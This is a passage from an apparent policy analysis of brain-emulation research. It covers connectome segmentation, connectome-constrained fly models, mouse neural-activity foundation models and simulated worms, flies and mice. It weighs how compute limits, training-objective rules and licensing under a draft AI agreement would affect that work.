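Low computation is not enough to separate this research from AI development, because a new method can be valuable to AI developers even if its inventors tested it on a small model. So far, connectomics has mostly borrowed its methods from general computer vision. The flood-filling network uses connections between layers that other researchers had developed for recognising photographs. *Convolutional nets for reconstructing neural circuits from brain images* (2019) points out that the network's basic idea was already known in computer vision as "object mask extension". The fly project predicted synaptic chemistry with ResNet50, a standard image classifier.

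At least one network designed for biomedical segmentation has spread well beyond it. In 2015 Olaf Ronneberger and two colleagues introduced U-Net, a network for segmenting biomedical images, and tested it on electron micrographs of a fruit fly larva's nerve cord. By 2022 a version of U-Net was at the core of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. A regulator reading the 2015 paper would have correctly concluded that U-Net was meant for a narrow biomedical task. The example does not show that segmentation research is dangerous, because an image generator is a long way from superintelligence, but it does show that a method's narrow original purpose is poor evidence that its later uses will also be narrow.

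The maps themselves could also be useful to AI developers. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, one of the fly project's partners, predicts in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* that future connectomes will probably encourage brain-inspired AI. Carlos Ribeiro, another member of the project, told Live Science that the fly's architecture could suggest principles for more efficient artificial systems. Neither gives an example, and scientists often make such claims when they announce results. This concern is about publishing maps, so restricting the software would be a clumsy way to address it.

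A more practical difficulty is that segmentation may come to need much more compute. Training runs are small now because human labels are scarce. Huang and colleagues expect self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on images that nobody has labelled, to help with proofreading. A laboratory could then train on all 160 trillion voxels of the fly. At the songbird rate, running a flood-filling network over that many voxels would take about 10^22 FLOP, and training usually takes around three times as much compute as running. A self-supervised model of similar design could therefore need official approval.

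### Three possible rules

A freeze on training segmentation models would be the simplest rule, but it would tie laboratories to the tissues and microscopes they already knew, because these models do not transfer well. Laboratories could keep the models they had when the halt began, and an inspector would only have to compare each one with a registered copy. But the fly team had to train a separate network to tell muscle from nerve cord. Its synapse detector also missed many synapses in one part of the visual system, where they look different, so the team trained a new one. Huang and colleagues still describe reusing a model's training on a new dataset as a goal. A freeze would also come just as expansion microscopy was producing a new kind of image. Laboratories could go on improving hand-written tools such as NEURD, though probably not fast enough to make up for the loss.

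A second rule would allow retraining, but only on images of brains. This would suit the fly project well, because its proofreaders' decisions all came from its own images. But Januszewski and Jain report that adding synthetic neurons to the training data made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate, and the rule would forbid this because synthetic neurons are not images of brains. The rule would also let a laboratory take a powerful vision model trained on billions of photographs and retrain it on a few brain images. It would work better if it covered everything the model had ever trained on and allowed synthetic data made from brain maps. Even with these changes, it would not have prevented the invention of U-Net.

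Licensing new architectures would address that problem directly, but officials would have to predict which designs will matter outside neuroscience and decide what counts as new. Januszewski and colleagues tried several depths and several ways of connecting layers before settling on their network, and Huang and colleagues added an extra input to a standard design. If each change needed a licence, ordinary engineering could go only as fast as officials approved licences.

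The second and third rules work better together. Laboratories could retrain any design published before the halt if they used only brain data and stayed under a computation limit, but they would need a licence for a substantially different design. If this combined rule had taken effect in 2020, the male fly project could have gone ahead almost unchanged, because flood-filling networks, ResNet50 and the main components of Autoproof were already public. PATHFINDER, which produced the largest saving, might have needed a licence, so slow licensing could add years to mapping a mouse connectome.

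A laboratory might also avoid training by having a general-purpose AI agent do the proofreading, examining the images and making decisions as a person would. Running an existing agent is inference, so none of these rules would prevent it. But if the laboratory retrained the agent to read brain images better, it would be improving a general model, perhaps in ways that helped with other visual work. An exemption for segmentation should not cover this retraining, because the reason for the exemption is that a segmentation network can't do anything else.

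## A model of the fly's visual system with parameters fitted by training

A segmentation network is no longer needed once the wiring map is complete. Turning that map into a working brain model is harder to separate from AI development, because modellers often use AI companies' training methods to estimate the parameters missing from the map. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) does this for the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects motion. Its network is "connectome-constrained", meaning that the wiring comes from a connectome and an algorithm fits the remaining parameters.

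### The wiring and the missing numbers

The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by 1,513,231 connections. The neurons sit in 721 repeating columns, each of which handles one point in the fly's field of view. Because the team did not have a map of every column, they worked out the typical wiring around a column from 1,801 reconstructed neurons and repeated it across the eye. This shortcut is reasonable because the real tissue is very regular.

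Each neuron follows a version of the leaky equation described earlier, but without spikes, since many of these cells do not produce them:

τ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + V_rest + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(Vⱼ) + eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the light reaching the neuron, which is zero for every cell except the photoreceptors. The function f is zero while the sending neuron's voltage is negative, and rises in proportion to the voltage above that. The strength of each connection, w, is a product of three numbers:

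w = α × σ × N

N is the number of synapses in the connectome. σ is +1 if the connection excites the receiving cell and −1 if it inhibits it. The team inferred most of these signs from the genes that each cell type uses for chemical signalling, and guessed the rest. The review *Connectomes* warns that errors in such signs carry over into a model's activity. α is the strength of a single synapse, which the team could not measure and had to fit.

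Lappalainen and colleagues kept the number of fitted parameters small by sharing them. All neurons of one type have the same τ and V_rest, and all connections from one type to another have the same α. That leaves 65 values of τ, 65 of V_rest (one large cell type counts twice) and 604 of α, or 734 in total. They calculate that a network of this size with no restrictions would have about 2.2 billion free parameters. Sharing parameters by cell type reduces this to 3 million, and allowing connections only between nearby columns reduces it to 385,000. Knowing which types connect reduces it to 55,000, and knowing the synapse counts reduces it to 734.

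The repetition alone therefore removes more than 99% of the unknown parameters. A model of a brain region without such regular columns would have far more parameters to fit, even with a perfect connectome.

### Fitting by backpropagation

The team fitted the 734 parameters by training the model to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of movement at each point in a video. The videos came from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which researchers know the true motion in every frame. A small additional network, the decoder, converts the activity of the model's neurons into an estimate. The decoder receives activity from only one instant at a time, so it cannot detect motion by itself and the fly network has to do so.

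The model is trained by backpropagation through time. The program feeds the model a 19-frame clip and calculates every neuron's voltage in steps of 20 milliseconds. It compares the decoder's estimates with the true motion, then works backwards through each step, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. A single α affects many connections at many moments, so the program adds up all the effects. The optimizer, which adjusts the parameters, ran for about 250,000 rounds in PyTorch, a standard deep learning library.

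The training used no recordings of neurons, so the team could use recordings to test the model. They trained 50 versions because several sets of parameters might fit the same wiring and task. They then compared these versions with the findings of 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. The median prediction of the 50 versions was right for all 32, and the version that did best on the task was right for 30. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5, the fly's best-known motion detectors.

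Both the wiring and the training contributed to the model's accuracy. Versions with the correct wiring but random parameters predicted the light and dark preferences well and sensitivity to direction poorly. Versions trained with only the connections between cell types, without the wiring of individual cells, predicted activity poorly.

However, training on the task did not reliably reproduce some details of the fly's visual system. In a living fly, the T4c neurons respond to upward motion. Some of the 50 versions matched this, but in others T4c responded to downward motion or had no directional preference. The average task error was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, a difference of less than 0.4%.

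### Adding recordings or behaviour

A few recordings can settle such questions. When the team kept only the versions of the model with the correct T4c response, two of the cell types that feed into T4c also responded correctly. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a theory of when this works. One artificial network, the teacher, stood in for a brain. They gave a second network, the student, the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, and trained it to match the activity of a sample of the teacher's neurons.

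From recordings of a small sample of neurons, the student could predict the activity of the rest well above chance. The number of recordings it needed depended on how complex the teacher's overall activity was, not on how many neurons the teacher had. Without the wiring, the prediction failed. This is encouraging for emulating a large brain from limited recordings, but a teacher network is much easier to emulate than a living brain because the student's map is exactly right. Real maps contain errors, and *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that differences between reconstructions of one fly circuit are enough to break trained models.

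Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, fitted a network to behaviour without using wiring data. They silenced 23 types of visual neuron in male flies, usually one type at a time, and recorded how the males chased and sang to females. Their network takes in a reconstruction of what the male saw and predicts his movements and song. All the information passes through 23 units in the middle, one for each silenced type or pair of types. When the training data came from a fly with a silenced type, they set the matching unit to zero. This method, called knockout training, pushes each unit to play the same part in behaviour as the real neurons.

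The team then recorded the activity of five of the types in living flies. The model's units accounted for about 35% of the non-noise variation in these responses, although the model had never been trained on neural activity. This is a success for the method, but Cowley and colleagues state that the parts of the network on either side of the 23 units lack biological realism. Most of this model is simulation by the definition in the 2025 emulation report.

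### Does filling the gaps build an AI?

The 2026 forum post that calls emulation research harmful on balance mentions both fly models in an argument against filling gaps by training. A team that cannot measure part of a brain will be tempted to train that part until the whole thing works. It is much easier to find a part that works than to find the part that a human has, and training signals for usefulness are easier to obtain than signals for being human. Each filled gap would therefore add a lot of capability and little fidelity. The post describes a hypothetical emulation that behaves like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly becomes something else, because its learning rules came from an optimizer.

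The natural reply is that measured wiring leaves the optimizer little freedom. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They copied each network's wiring, trained the connection strengths from scratch, and compared the copy's neurons with the original's. When the original had only 10% of the possible connections, the median correlation was 0.85. At 80%, it fell to 0.38. When they also used rough measurements of the connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density tested. Brains are sparsely connected, which supports the reply.

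Later work on the fly model has had more mixed results. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) silenced T4 and T5 in all 50 versions. This removed most of the motion detection in 40 of them, so the other ten apparently relied partly on other cells. Dhawan also tested an illusion in which a stationary pattern of gradual fades and sharp edges makes real flies turn. He expected at least 35 versions to respond as flies do to both forms of the pattern, but none did. Dhawan also cites Karaneen and colleagues, who retrained the model and found that good task performance does not reliably identify the versions that match experiments.

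The critic is therefore right that training can produce a working part that differs from the animal's. The evidence here weighs against the critic's other claim, that capability advances rapidly. Dhawan compared the ten best fly models with ordinary image-processing networks on the same motion task. The fly models' error was 6% lower than that of a program that always answers "no motion", compared with 9% lower for an ordinary network with the same number of fitted parameters and 15% lower for one with about a million. Some of the test clips may have been in the fly models' training data, which should have helped them. The models built from a fly's wiring still did worse, but the wiring may not be the reason, because their decoder and training schedule also differed from those of the ordinary networks.

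Neither fly model has plasticity, though, and the post's main concern is learning rules in human brains. A better test of that concern would keep the wiring and train everything else for a purpose the engineers chose. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) did this with the male fly connectome in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*. They kept which neurons connect, discarded the synapse counts, and fitted a separate strength for each of 25.6 million connections. One copy of the network learned to add numbers with sums up to 100, and another learned to describe touches on a fly's legs in simple English.

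The addition network got 93% of new sums right, compared with 68% for networks in which the team had scrambled the connections but kept the number at each neuron the same. In the language test, the network with the fly's wiring scored 62% and the scrambled networks 44%, with chance at 17%. So the fly's wiring seems to help with tasks that flies don't perform. An ordinary, densely connected network with as many parameters scored only 9% on the language test. That is below chance, so the network probably failed to train, and its score is weak evidence on whether fly wiring outperforms a well-engineered network.

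Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found no such advantage when training the visual model, but stopped training after ten steps and used scrambled networks that kept at least two-thirds of the original connections. It remains unclear whether brain wiring is useful to AI developers, but some researchers are already trying to use it. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) describes a reusable network based on the fly's visual system, with applications that include human MRI scans.

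### What a regulator could measure

All these teams start with fly data and train with standard deep-learning tools, so a regulator would need a measurable quantity that distinguishes a model of a fly from an AI that uses a fly's wiring.

| Model | Taken from the fly | Fitted by training | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lappalainen and colleagues | Wiring, synapse counts and most signs | 734 parameters, plus the decoder | Estimate motion in film clips |
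| Cowley and colleagues | Behaviour after silencing 23 sets of neurons | The whole network | Predict a male's movements and song |
| Cho and colleagues | Which neurons connect | 25.6 million connection strengths | Add numbers or describe touches |

Training computation is the easiest to check and the least informative. Lappalainen and colleagues trained on four clips at a time, each about 40 steps long. Allowing a generous 10 FLOP per connection per step, and tripling the total to include the backward calculation, one version took about:

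250,000 × 4 × 40 × 1.5 × 10^6 × 10 × 3 ≈ 2 × 10^15 FLOP

Even if the decoder doubled this figure, all 50 versions would have needed only about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly 50,000 times less than the draft agreement's reporting threshold of 10^22. Cho and colleagues trained their language network on four million tokens, or units of text. At 100 network updates per token, training took about 6 × 10^16 FLOP. The draft agreement would not affect either project. A threshold of 10^16 FLOP per run would permit the fly model and prohibit the language network, but the margin is small. A single fly model with more realistic neurons could exceed that limit, and the 50 versions together used more computation than one training run of the language network.

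The share of parameters that a laboratory fits depends on how officials count, though it seems a more relevant measure. The visual model has 2,959 fixed parameters and 734 fitted ones, so 20% are fitted. Dhawan also counts the decoder's 7,427 fitted parameters, which raises the share to 73%. An official could instead count connections and get 100%, because each of the 1.5 million connections depends on a fitted α.

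Counting fitted parameters per connection works better. The visual model has about one for every 2,000 connections, while the network of Cho and colleagues has one for each connection. But ordinary image-processing networks also reuse a few parameters across many connections, so a low ratio is meaningful only if an inspector can confirm that the wiring matches a real connectome. A strict limit would also favor crude models, because a team that replaced the simple neuron equation with a realistic one would have more parameters to fit and might exceed the limit by making its emulation more faithful.

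The training objective separates these cases best. A rule could permit training only to match recordings or behaviour from the animal whose brain the team is copying. This would allow the work of Cowley and colleagues but forbid the visual model, whose objective came from an animated film. To allow the visual model, the rule could also permit training on tasks that the copied circuit performs in the living animal, as long as the laboratory tests the result against recordings it did not use in training. The visual model would then qualify because flies detect motion, but the network of Cho and colleagues would still be forbidden because flies do not do addition.

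Some cases would still be hard to classify. Dehghani and colleagues used the wiring and activity of nearly 12,000 neurons from mouse visual cortex to build networks that beat ordinary ones at three decision-making tasks. A laboratory doing such work could argue that it counts as brain emulation because mice make decisions too. Inspectors would also need reliable records of what each model was trained on, which even honest laboratories do not always keep. Dhawan could not determine from the published files which film clips Lappalainen and colleagues had used to train their released models and which they had held back.

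For human brains, the exception for natural tasks would permit almost anything, because people write, program and prove theorems, the abilities AI companies train for. Even an objective limited to human behaviour would be too broad, since it would also allow training a language model to predict what people write. A rule for human tissue would probably have to require recordings of neural activity as the objective, with the measured wiring held fixed.

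## Large models trained on recordings of mouse brain activity

For the fly models, the safest training objective to permit was matching the animal's own recordings. But engineers can train a large neural network on that objective without copying any neurons. The result is a foundation model of neural activity, a network trained on many animals' recordings to predict activity in new animals or under new stimuli. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes a prominent example, a model of mouse visual cortex. It is the hardest case in present research to classify because it is built and trained like ordinary AI but only predicts brain activity.

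### Recordings and wiring from one mouse

The model's most important use has been in MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), the project that produced the cubic-millimetre map of mouse visual cortex. In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons as an example of an impossible request. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to what Crick described, for one mouse.

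The team first filmed activity in about 75,900 of the mouse's excitatory neurons, which tend to make other neurons fire, while the mouse watched videos with its head held still. This took 14 sessions over about a week. The team then cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices and photographed the slices with five electron microscopes over six months. Software traced more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses.

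Experts aligned the two sets of images using landmarks such as branching blood vessels, then identified 15,439 of the recorded neurons in the wiring map. Two automatic methods produced the same match for 29,620 neurons, and these matches agreed with the experts' 89% of the time. The wiring map is much less complete than the recordings, since people had checked the axons of only 1,433 neurons by September 2024. All the data is public.

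### How the model works

Wang and colleagues did not use the wiring to build their model. The model has four parts. The perspective module uses the position of the mouse's pupil to calculate which part of the screen falls on which part of the retina. The modulation module takes in running speed and pupil size, which indicate how alert the mouse is. Both modules feed the core, which holds most of the model's capacity. The core applies small filters that detect patterns across space and time in the video, then recurrent layers that carry information from one moment to the next. AI engineers use both techniques for ordinary video. The core outputs a grid with 512 numbers, called features, at each position in the visual field.

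The fourth part, the readout, turns these features into the activity of a particular neuron. It selects one position in the grid and calculates:

r = exp(w · h + b)

Here r is the predicted activity, h is the 512 features at that position, w is a list of 512 weights belonging to the neuron, and b is a constant. Training adjusts all four parts together to reduce the loss, added up over every neuron and moment:

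loss = Σ (r − y log r)

Training moves the predicted activity, r, towards the recorded activity, y, because for any value of y the loss is smallest when r equals y. Nothing in the model corresponds to a synapse, and the predicted neurons do not affect one another. By the definitions in the 2025 emulation report, the model is a simulation and not an emulation.

The team trained one core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. They then froze the core and fitted only the other three parts for each new mouse, assuming that mice process images in much the same way and differ mainly in the details.

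### What it predicted

Wang and colleagues scored the model by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the correlation a perfect model could achieve given the noise in the recordings. With the shared core, the median score across neurons exceeded 0.65 on unfamiliar natural videos in every new mouse after less than 30 minutes of training data. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. The shared core also improved predictions for kinds of stimulus absent from the training data, such as flashing dots and moving noise. For drifting striped patches, a model with the shared core reached 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video, while a model trained from scratch needed over an hour.

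This saving mattered most for the MICrONS mouse. Each session had produced only about 42 minutes of training data, and nobody could record more because mapping had destroyed the brain. The shared core raised median scores from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76. Researchers can now run new videos through the model and estimate how the dead mouse's neurons would have responded.

The readout weights also contained information about anatomy, although the training data had none. From a neuron's 512 weights alone, a simple classifier identified which of four visual areas it came from with 68% accuracy (chance was 25%), and which of 11 cell types it belonged to with 32% accuracy (chance was 9%). The weights improved the cell-type predictions even when the classifier was also given each neuron's depth. This suggests the classifier wasn't relying only on differences in depth between cell types, or on the changes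 in recording quality that come with depth. Its 32% accuracy is still much too low for labelling individual cells.

*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's predictions with the wiring. For each of 148 neurons, the team compared the cells it connected to with cells that came within 5 micrometres of its axon but formed no synapse with it. Neurons that the model predicted would respond to similar visual patterns were more likely to be connected. Neurons that responded to the same part of the screen were no more likely to be connected, once the team had accounted for how close the cells' branches were.

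### Larger models, and models of people

*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots, on recordings of 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. The recordings contain about 150 billion individual readings of neural activity. During training, the network fills in hidden parts of the data, so the same model can forecast activity, predict some neurons from others, or estimate the mouse's running speed from neural activity.

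The version with 80 million parameters forecast the next second of activity with a correlation of 0.25, or 0.34 if it also received the video. These scores are not corrected for noise, so they are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues. On the main test from a public 2023 competition, OmniMouse scored 0.33 and the original winner 0.29. A version with 300 million parameters did hardly any better, whereas training on more recordings improved performance on every task. Willeke and colleagues hope that larger and richer datasets will produce qualitatively new abilities, as they believe has happened with language models, but their own results so far show only gradual gains.

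Meta built TRIBE v2, a model of human brains, from fMRI scans of more than 700 volunteers who were given images, podcasts, videos and text. These scans track blood flow and are far too coarse to show single neurons. The model can predict brain responses for people and languages that were not in its training data. Meta hopes such work will help treat neurological conditions and improve AI systems.

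### Measuring instrument or AI model

Emulation researchers have good reason to want these models. Schons considers the central challenge of emulation to be getting the data needed to set each neuron's parameters correctly. Jain and Lichtman propose inferring missing parameters from recordings and wiring of the same tissue, and MICrONS provides both. A model that extends short recordings would help with this, and might later help test a finished emulation. On this view, the model is a measuring instrument, and using a neural network for it matters no more than using one for segmentation.

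The wiring study gives some support to this view. Ding and colleagues trained ordinary recurrent networks on a simple classification task and found that similar units became connected there too. Cutting those connections reduced performance more than cutting random ones. AI developers would gain little from learning this particular rule from a mouse, since their networks can learn it through training.

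However, the model is accurate only for some measurements. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) compared the published model, layer by layer, with recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex. The recurrent layers were the most like the brain. The early layers included a group of units that responded strongly to everything, which has no counterpart in the retina, and the readout owed its accuracy to many specialised features that did not look biological. Bertram and colleagues call the model a "partial digital twin". Models of the human brain have a similar problem, as *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* (2026) notes that many different networks can be consistent with the same human brain data. A researcher can reasonably use the mouse model to predict responses to a new video, but should not trust it to predict what happens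 when a cell is silenced.

Those findings also support the opposite view, that this is an AI model trained on unusual data. If a network predicts brain activity by methods that brains do not use, some of the work of improving it is AI engineering. For example, OmniMouse's method of dividing training among many chips set a record in the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Article VIII of the draft agreement could restrict a method that made AI dramatically cheaper to develop, whatever its inventors used it for. One record on a small model probably falls well short of that, but the method transferred directly from brain modelling to language models and required no discovery about the brain.

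None of these studies used the trained weights to make an AI system more capable, so the evidence for concern comes from their methods and ambitions. Wang and colleagues describe their long-term aim as deciphering the algorithms behind natural intelligence. An exemption written only for brain emulation might not cover their model, because it does not copy a brain. The model may not need an exemption, since the draft's definition of AI could exclude a model that only predicts recorded activity. A government that wanted to permit this research and keep it from becoming prohibited AI development would need a rule written for it.

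### What different limits would cost

The government could limit the training data to brain recordings, the animal's behaviour and the stimuli it received. The mouse models would qualify if the permitted stimuli included films and sports clips. OmniMouse's video layers started from random values, so they carried over no earlier AI training. The rule would restrict human research more. Willeke and colleagues cite a 2025 model that predicts brain scans from embeddings, the numerical summaries that other neural networks produce from video, text and sound, and the rule would exclude those networks. It would also leave a large loophole, because a company could record volunteers while they wrote software and train on both the recordings and the code. Closing this loophole would require regulating what volunteers may do in a scanner, which would seriously intrude on research into language and reasoning.

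A rule limiting the output to neural activity would not stop a model from learning information useful for other tasks. Parida, Wingert and colleagues (2026), in *A low-dimensional, generalizable encoding manifold for auditory cortex*, trained a network to predict the activity of over 3,000 neurons in ferrets listening to natural sounds. They never trained it to categorise the sounds, but the categories were easier to read from the activity of its later layers than from that of its earlier ones. Anyone with a copy of such a model could add an output that named the categories. Yet the rule would stop OmniMouse from estimating gaze and running speed, the tasks that benefited most from additional data. Read strictly, it would also forbid predicting cell types from readout weights.

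A limit on scale would cost little at present. Wang and colleagues' training schedule covers about 36 million video frames. Even at a trillion FLOP per frame, the total would be 3.6 × 10^19, less than 1% of the draft agreement's reporting threshold of 10^22. OmniMouse comes closer. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, its largest version needs about 10^13 FLOP for each two-second training example. Over 250,000 steps on 80 H100 chips, it would reach the threshold only if every chip processed about 50 examples per step:

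250,000 × 80 × 50 × 10^13 = 10^22 FLOP

The run was therefore probably below the threshold, but 80 chips is five times the number that a laboratory may keep outside a declared facility. A cap near the 80-million-parameter version would hardly affect current predictions of mouse vision. For still images, *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues, 2025) used networks with only two layers. But Willeke and colleagues had to train a larger model to discover that the extra parameters helped little, and a cap would prevent anyone from checking again when there is more data.

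Officials would also have to decide which parameters to count. OmniMouse has separate parameters for every recorded neuron, so the "80-million" version has 894 million in total, and a cap on the total would penalise laboratories for recording more cells. Published descriptions may also omit details needed to count parameters. A year after their mouse model appeared, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2026) disclosed in *Author Correction* that it averages the predictions of four parallel networks, which the original methods section had not mentioned.

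Banning the reuse of weights would do the most damage. Researchers would have to record about twice as much data from each new mouse. Predictions for the MICrONS mouse would get worse, and researchers couldn't collect more data from it to compensate. The University of Göttingen, where some of the model's developers work, expects researchers to test hypotheses on such models before testing them in living animals. Without shared models, they would have to do more of this testing on animals.

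A narrower rule could let laboratories share a core as long as they kept it frozen and fitted only the parts specific to a new animal. Wang and colleagues already work this way, and OmniMouse beat the previous best result on the 2023 competition with its shared layers frozen. Retraining the core on anything except brain recordings would require a licence. But inspectors cannot see what people do with weights they have downloaded. Laboratories could instead keep the weights on a server that accepts videos and returns predicted activity, but outsiders could then examine the inner layers, as Bertram and colleagues did, only if the server also returned the activity of those layers.

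## Simulated worms, flies and mice

The mouse foundation models predict what neurons will do without copying how they are connected. Other models simulate a nervous system from its wiring, sometimes inside a simulated body, and are the closest existing things to emulations. Once such a model can sense and act, people can connect it to things other than an animal's body, and in September 2026 programmers began connecting one to video games.

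### The worm

Biologists have had the wiring diagram of *C. elegans* longer than that of any other animal, but they still cannot emulate the worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT's McGovern Institute, concludes from this that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to supplement the diagram with the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole worm as it moves.

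OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, has built separate programs for the worm's nervous system and for a soft body that moves through fluid. BAAIWorm, published by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2024, connects a simulated brain and body in a feedback loop. It models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, with realistic shapes and ion channels. The wiring comes from the connectome, but an algorithm adjusted the strengths of the connections until the simulated neurons' activity rose and fell together as it does in recordings of real neurons. Those strengths stay fixed while the virtual worm zigzags towards food, so it cannot learn where the food was.

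### One equation for every neuron in a fly

The most influential fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, simulates a female fly's brain from its wiring, using the leaky integrate-and-fire equation. Every neuron has the same threshold and the same rate of leak. As in the visual model, the strength of a connection is the number of synapses, times a sign for excitation or inhibition, times the strength of one synapse. But Lappalainen and colleagues fitted 604 separate synapse strengths for the visual system alone, while Shiu and colleagues used a single value for the whole brain. Software predicts the signs from how each neuron's synapses look in the microscope images.

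The simulated brain is inactive until somebody stimulates it. To study feeding, the team stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons and checked which other neurons responded, especially MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis to eat. In the model, sugar and water activate MN9 and bitter tastes suppress the response to sugar, as in living flies. To study grooming, the team stimulated the neurons that sense touch on the antennae, and the activity spread to a small circuit that makes flies clean their antennae. The team also used light to activate particular neurons in living flies and see whether the proboscis moved. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments confirmed most of the model's predictions.

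That result is impressive for such a crude neuron model. But feeding and grooming are short, strongly wired reflexes, which this kind of model should handle best.

### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is a senior scientist, showed a video of a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself and searched for food. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) lists the four existing parts it was built from: the map of the female brain's 139,255 neurons, Shiu's model, a program for simulating spiking neurons, and NeuroMechFly, a physical model of a fly's body. Eon reported 91% behavioural accuracy without training the brain on any behaviour.

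The figure covers only a handful of behaviours. The brain map stops at the neck, so it does not include the motor neurons that move the legs. Eon had to infer the brain's commands and link them to the body. Minnick and colleagues note that programmers have written the controllers for such bodies by hand or trained them by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm rewards movements that work. A lifelike walk may therefore come largely from the controller. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a blog post, reports that Eon gave few details of how it made the connection. Its author, who is not a neuroscientist, took only about three days to join the brain code to the same virtual body and get it to shuffle forwards.

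The sharpest criticism of these simulations comes from *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), in which neuroscientists at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm's brain to a simulated fly's body. They randomly connected the fly's 148 body sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network, the decoder, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, because all the learning took place in the decoder. They did not report testing this, and *eLife*'s editors asked for more extensive analyses. But the demonstration still shows that realistic movement is poor evidence that a simulated brain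 is faithful to the original.

Eon's fly is less vulnerable to this objection than the sphinx, because its brain and body at least belong to the same species. A better defence would be to scramble the wiring and see whether the behaviour disappears. Minnick and colleagues did this with a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, which lets signals travel from sensory neurons to leg motor neurons. They kept Shiu's neuron equation and all its parameters, and trained nothing. Two fixed rules connected the 172,433 neurons to the body. One determined how strongly smells and approaching objects stimulated the senses, and the other converted motor neuron firing into steps.

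Twenty simulated flies, each with different starting conditions, searched nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour and reached 95% of the sources on average. When the team shuffled the connections between neurons, while preserving how many each neuron had and whether they were excitatory or inhibitory, the flies reached 18%. When the team replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, the flies reached only 2%, so the flies in the original runs were responding to what they smelled.

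The same study shows how much the map leaves out. Of 15 pathways whose function biologists know, only seven passed the team's tests without help. The escape reflex failed at its last step because it relies on an electrical synapse, which the map does not include. One pair of neurons turns a living fly towards the side where it is active, but it turned the simulated body the other way.

### The mouse

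No one has a wiring diagram of a whole mouse brain, so mouse models rely much more on statistics. The Allen Institute in Seattle lists a 230,000-neuron model of a column of visual cortex among the current models. In November 2025, scientists from the institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and Fugaku took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

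The properties of the model's neurons came from recordings of single cells, and the connections between regions came from an atlas. The team had to fill in the individual synapses according to probabilities. They did not fit the whole model to recordings from a behaving mouse or train it to do any task, and it has no plasticity and no body. The project was mainly a test of whether a supercomputer could run that many detailed neurons. It would be hard to call the model an emulation of any particular mouse under the 2025 emulation report's definition.

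### The fly goes online

Janelia chose an open licence for the male fly connectome, so anyone may use it. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the data had been online since June 2026 and that the full table of connections is a file of only 1.1 gigabytes. The publicity came with the finished paper on 3 September.

The next day Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, posted a video of the whole network of 166,700 neurons controlling a fly in *Minecraft*. Smith wrote that he had built it with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* (Ferreira, 2026) describes how other programmers soon had the fly parking cars, trading bitcoin and writing LinkedIn posts. Huxiu's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026) explains that in Smith's version, events in the game stimulate the network, and its activity then influences which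 action the fly takes, such as flying or grooming. Smith had to design the rules for both steps.

The programmers' original posts show that they handled learning differently. On 6 September Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, announced that he was training the fly to play *Doom*. According to his description, quoted in Gizmodo (2026), each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, the network's activity controls the game, and damage to the player stimulates two dopamine cells "as reinforcement". This imitates how a real fly learns to avoid unpleasant things. After more than 6,000 rounds the fly was still a poor player, according to the *PC Gamer* report in Slashdot's *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom* (2026).

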